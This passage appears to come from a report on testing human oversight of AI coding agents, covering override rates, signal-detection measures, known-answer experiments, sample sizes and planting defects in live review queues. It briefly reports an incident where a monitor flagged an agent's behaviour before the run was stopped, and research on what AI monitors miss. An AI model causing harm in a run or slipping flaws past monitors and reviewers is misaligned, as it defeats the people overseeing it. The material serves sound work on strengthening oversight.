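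Speed matters when an agent is still causing harm, and a test should measure it as the time until somebody stops the agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

### What override rates can show

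Suppose a coordinator's recommendation is wrong on 50 of 1,000 changes, and an owner overrides it ten times. If all ten overrides are right, the owner has caught a fifth of the coordinator's errors. If all ten are wrong, the owner has caught none and added ten new errors. The override rate is 1% in both cases. A low rate like Cloudflare's could therefore result from good advice, habitual deference or both.

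*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. An owner who never overrides a system known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing. But similar rates don't prove the owner is reviewing well. In the car-price experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the AI was wrong 25% of the time and people overrode it 30.5% of the time, yet about two-thirds of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

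*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight, and advises teams to review individual cases as well. These should include cases where the human agreed with the AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of those for rubber-stamping.

### A controlled test with known answers

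The most direct test is to have owners decide on changes whose correct answers the researchers already know. Each owner might decide on 16 changes, which at ten minutes each would fill two sessions of 80 minutes:

| What the reviewers concluded | Defective changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| One objects and the rest pass it | 4 | 4 |
| One passes it and the rest object | 2 | 2 |
| All pass it | 2 | 2 |

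The dissenting reviewer is right in six of its 12 cases, so owners can't do well by always following or always ignoring it. They also can't do well by rejecting everything, as people could have in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

The defective changes can come from the team's past incidents, or researchers can plant a defect by removing something necessary from a good change. Planted defects should pass the existing tests, because owners need little help with a change that fails them. A second expert should carefully check the sound changes too, since an unnoticed defect in one would make a correct rejection look like a mistake. The team should then run its real reviewers on a large pool of cases and select those that fit the table, because invented verdicts might not resemble the ones owners will see.

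The main measures are the share of defective changes that owners reject and the share of sound changes that they reject. Owners should also be able to answer "uncertain". Guo and colleagues include these answers in the totals for both shares, so owners cannot raise the share of defective changes they catch by answering "uncertain" on hard cases.

An owner who rejects a change should have to name the problem. Otherwise an owner who rejects the refund change because of a confusing variable name gets credit for catching the double refund.

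The test should record how long owners take to decide, separately for right and wrong decisions, and log which evidence each owner opened and whether they ran the attached test. These logs show what an owner could have seen, but not how carefully they thought. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it. But people who resolved a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading.

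If owners also give a provisional answer before they see the reviewers' findings, researchers can calculate RAIR and RSR, the two measures of reliance that Tsuchiya and Baba used. All groups or none should do this, because answering first may change how people decide.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

A display can increase the number of defects caught just by making owners reject more of everything. *Signal detection theory* separates this effect from a real improvement in judgement. Let H be the share of defective changes that owners reject and F the share of sound changes that they reject. Then

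d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28. *Sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well owners tell defective changes from sound ones. *Response bias*, c, measures how much evidence they need before they reject a change. A lower c means they reject more readily.

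Suppose a team tries two additions to its current display. One is a red banner that warns owners to be careful, and the other is a test they can run:

| Display | Defects caught | Sound changes rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With a red banner | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| With a runnable test | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |

The banner and the runnable test both raise the catch rate to 75%, but only the test improves d′. If 50 of every 1,000 changes are defective, the banner catches about seven or eight more defects and makes owners reject 95 more sound changes. The banner is worthwhile only if missing a defect does more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a sound change, and a team in that position could instead just ask its owners to be stricter.

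Applying the same formulas to Mishra and colleagues' results shows a shift in the other direction. When people could see that the partial verdicts agreed, d′ for detecting the AI's errors hardly changed (0.23 without the partial verdicts and 0.17 with them), but c rose from 0.43 to 0.76, which means people needed more evidence before they would overrule the AI.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that accuracy alone can hide a shift in how much evidence people need before they decide. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some people had no help, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the AI's evidence without seeing a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′, a measure of how well people distinguish sets that contain the theme from sets that don't, differed significantly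 between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present.

People who explored the evidence without a recommendation used about the same decision criterion (c) as people with no help, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity (d′), but their knowledge made no difference to c, so a test that uses only experts would still need to measure bias.

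If an owner catches every defect, z(100%) is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one to each total. The usual d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much for sound cases as for defective ones. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, a study with professional airport screeners, found that d′ can be misleading for their work and recommends reporting another measure, dₐ, alongside it. A team should always publish H and F as well, so that others can apply a different formula.

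### Testing dissent and evidence together

Visible dissent may help only when owners can check who is right. A two-by-two experiment can test this by combining two choices. The display either merges the reviewers' findings into one verdict or shows that they disagree, and it supports each claim with either an agent's testimony or the result of an independent check. For a defective version of the refund change, the four displays might read as follows. The results are invented and cover all 16 cases:

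| Display | What the owner reads | Defects caught | Sound changes rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged verdict, testimony | "One warning: an agent reports that a repeated request may pay twice." | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
| Visible dissent, testimony | "The security agent reports that a repeated request may pay twice. The correctness agent reports that it won't." | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |
| Merged verdict, grounded evidence | "One warning: a test sent the same request twice and recorded two payments." | 70% | 10% | 1.81 |
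| Visible dissent, grounded evidence | "The security and correctness agents disagree about repeated requests. A test sent one twice and recorded two payments." | 85% | 10% | 2.32 |

In these results, showing the dissent raises the catch rate by 15 percentage points with either kind of evidence. With testimony, the whole gain comes from owners being more suspicious of changes in general, while with grounded evidence they also get better at telling defective changes from sound ones. A team that compared only a merged verdict based on testimony with a visible dissent based on tests would see a large improvement, but couldn't tell whether the dissent or the tests had produced it.

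All four displays should show the same recommendation and take about the same time to read. The grounded evidence must be as imperfect as in real use, because if the attached test always reveals the right answer, the experiment shows only that owners can read a test result. The tests should come from the team's own system and include some that pass because they check the wrong thing.

Each owner should use only one of the displays, since habits may carry over from one to another. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of carryover between tasks. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but they are a good reason to vary the order of the cases.

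### How many decisions does a test need?

Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in defects caught from 60% to 75%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of decisions on defective changes that it needs for each display is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

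where p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.75 and p is their average, 0.675. This gives 152. If half the cases are sound, each display needs 304 decisions in total.

The calculation assumes independent decisions, but a careful owner will tend to catch several defects and a careless one to miss several. If each owner decides on m defective changes and the correlation between one owner's results is r, the team has to multiply n by

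1 + (m − 1)r

The same correction reduces nine similar AI judges to about two independent ones. If each owner reviews eight defective changes and decisions by the same owner have a correlation of 0.1, each display needs 259 decisions instead of 152, which takes 33 owners.

In the two-by-two experiment, half the owners see dissent and, independently, half see grounded evidence, so about 68 owners in four equal groups are enough to test the effect of each feature. Detecting whether grounded evidence changes the effect of dissent by 15 percentage points takes about four times as many owners, or roughly 270.

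Recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too few cases. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who resolved a hidden defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In Mishra and colleagues' study, the car listings differed a lot in difficulty, and accuracy hardly varied between participants once the researchers accounted for the listings. They drew each person's 16 listings from a pool of 64 and used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between listings. With 240 people, they could reliably detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in overall accuracy.

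Few evaluations of oversight displays from 2025 and 2026 involve professional users, and those that do are small. The 12 technology employees judged 24 wrong answers with each display. If those decisions were independent, a test of that size could reliably detect an improvement only if the share of errors caught rose from 54% to about 90%. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that its display helped eight people answer questions about an agent's work faster and more accurately (93% correct, up from 80%), but they didn't have to accept or reject the work. None of these studies compared showing users a merged verdict with showing them the reviewers' disagreements.

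Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent records to find out what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

### Testing the display in real work

A controlled test can't show how owners behave after months of routine approvals. Random checks like those suggested for keeping owners alert can help show this if they cover changes an owner has already approved.

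A team can audit a larger share of risky changes, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall defect rate. Suppose it approves 900 low-risk changes and audits 45 of them, finding one defect. It also approves 100 high-risk changes and audits 50, finding five. Applying each group's defect rate to the whole group gives an estimated 20 defective low-risk changes and ten defective high-risk ones, or 3% of all 1,000. Dividing the six defects by the 95 audits would give 6.3%, about twice the corrected estimate.

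Defects that surface later also provide evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording how severe each defect was, what kind of review the work had received, and whether somebody found it during review, before production or afterwards. Comparisons need the same waiting period for every change, such as 90 days after merging, because recent changes have had less time to fail.

To compare displays in real work, a team can introduce the new one in stages and choose at random which groups switch first. Groups that haven't switched yet show what would have happened without the new display, which matters because the AI models and the workload may change during the rollout. Assigning whole groups is better than assigning individual changes, since an owner who learns to look for something on one display may keep looking for it on the other.

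If reverts or incidents rise sharply after the switch, the team can pause the rollout and investigate. But both are too rare to show a modest benefit quickly. Detecting a fall in the revert rate from 2% to 1.5% takes about 10,800 merged changes for each display, even if the changes are independent.

A revert rate is also ambiguous. It can rise because owners approve more defects or because they notice defects sooner, and it can fall because developers fix bad changes with further changes instead of reverting them. A rise in reverts along with a fall in serious incidents could be an improvement.

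### Planting defects in a live queue

Airports test baggage screeners by planting cases in their ordinary work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the equipment adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get little feedback, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. US clinical laboratories similarly have to analyse samples whose results the test organisers know but the laboratory doesn't.

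*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar measure for AI companies, the share of planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. To test an owner's display, that share should be split by whether the AI reviewers flagged the flaw. Suppose a team plants 100 flaws and the AI reviewers flag 80. The owners reject 60 of the 80 flagged changes and 2 of the other 20, so 38 flaws get through. Owners approved 20 of those despite seeing a warning, which a better display might prevent. No AI reviewer had flagged the other 18, so better reviewers would probably help more there.

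Planting defects also changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Students found more of these rare Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with known answers and feedback. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the added trials.

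If code review works the same way, planting double refunds might make owners better at spotting double refunds but do little for other defects. A team comparing two displays should therefore plant the same number and mix of defects in both. Owners may still do better than they normally would, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Artificial-looking defects would also be too easy to find, so it is better to adapt past bugs to the current code.

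Testing two displays with 152 planted defects each would take about 51 hours of owners' time, at ten minutes per defect. The merge system must block every planted change even if the owner approves it, and someone outside the review team must keep the list of planted changes.

Owners should know that the programme exists but not which changes are planted, and they should learn whether a change was planted as soon as they have decided on it. The team also has to decide beforehand who can see individual scores. Airports give more training to screeners whose scores are too low, but an owner who fears for their job may start rejecting sound work to be safe. Publishing only group results reduces that pressure, and the team needs only those results to compare displays.
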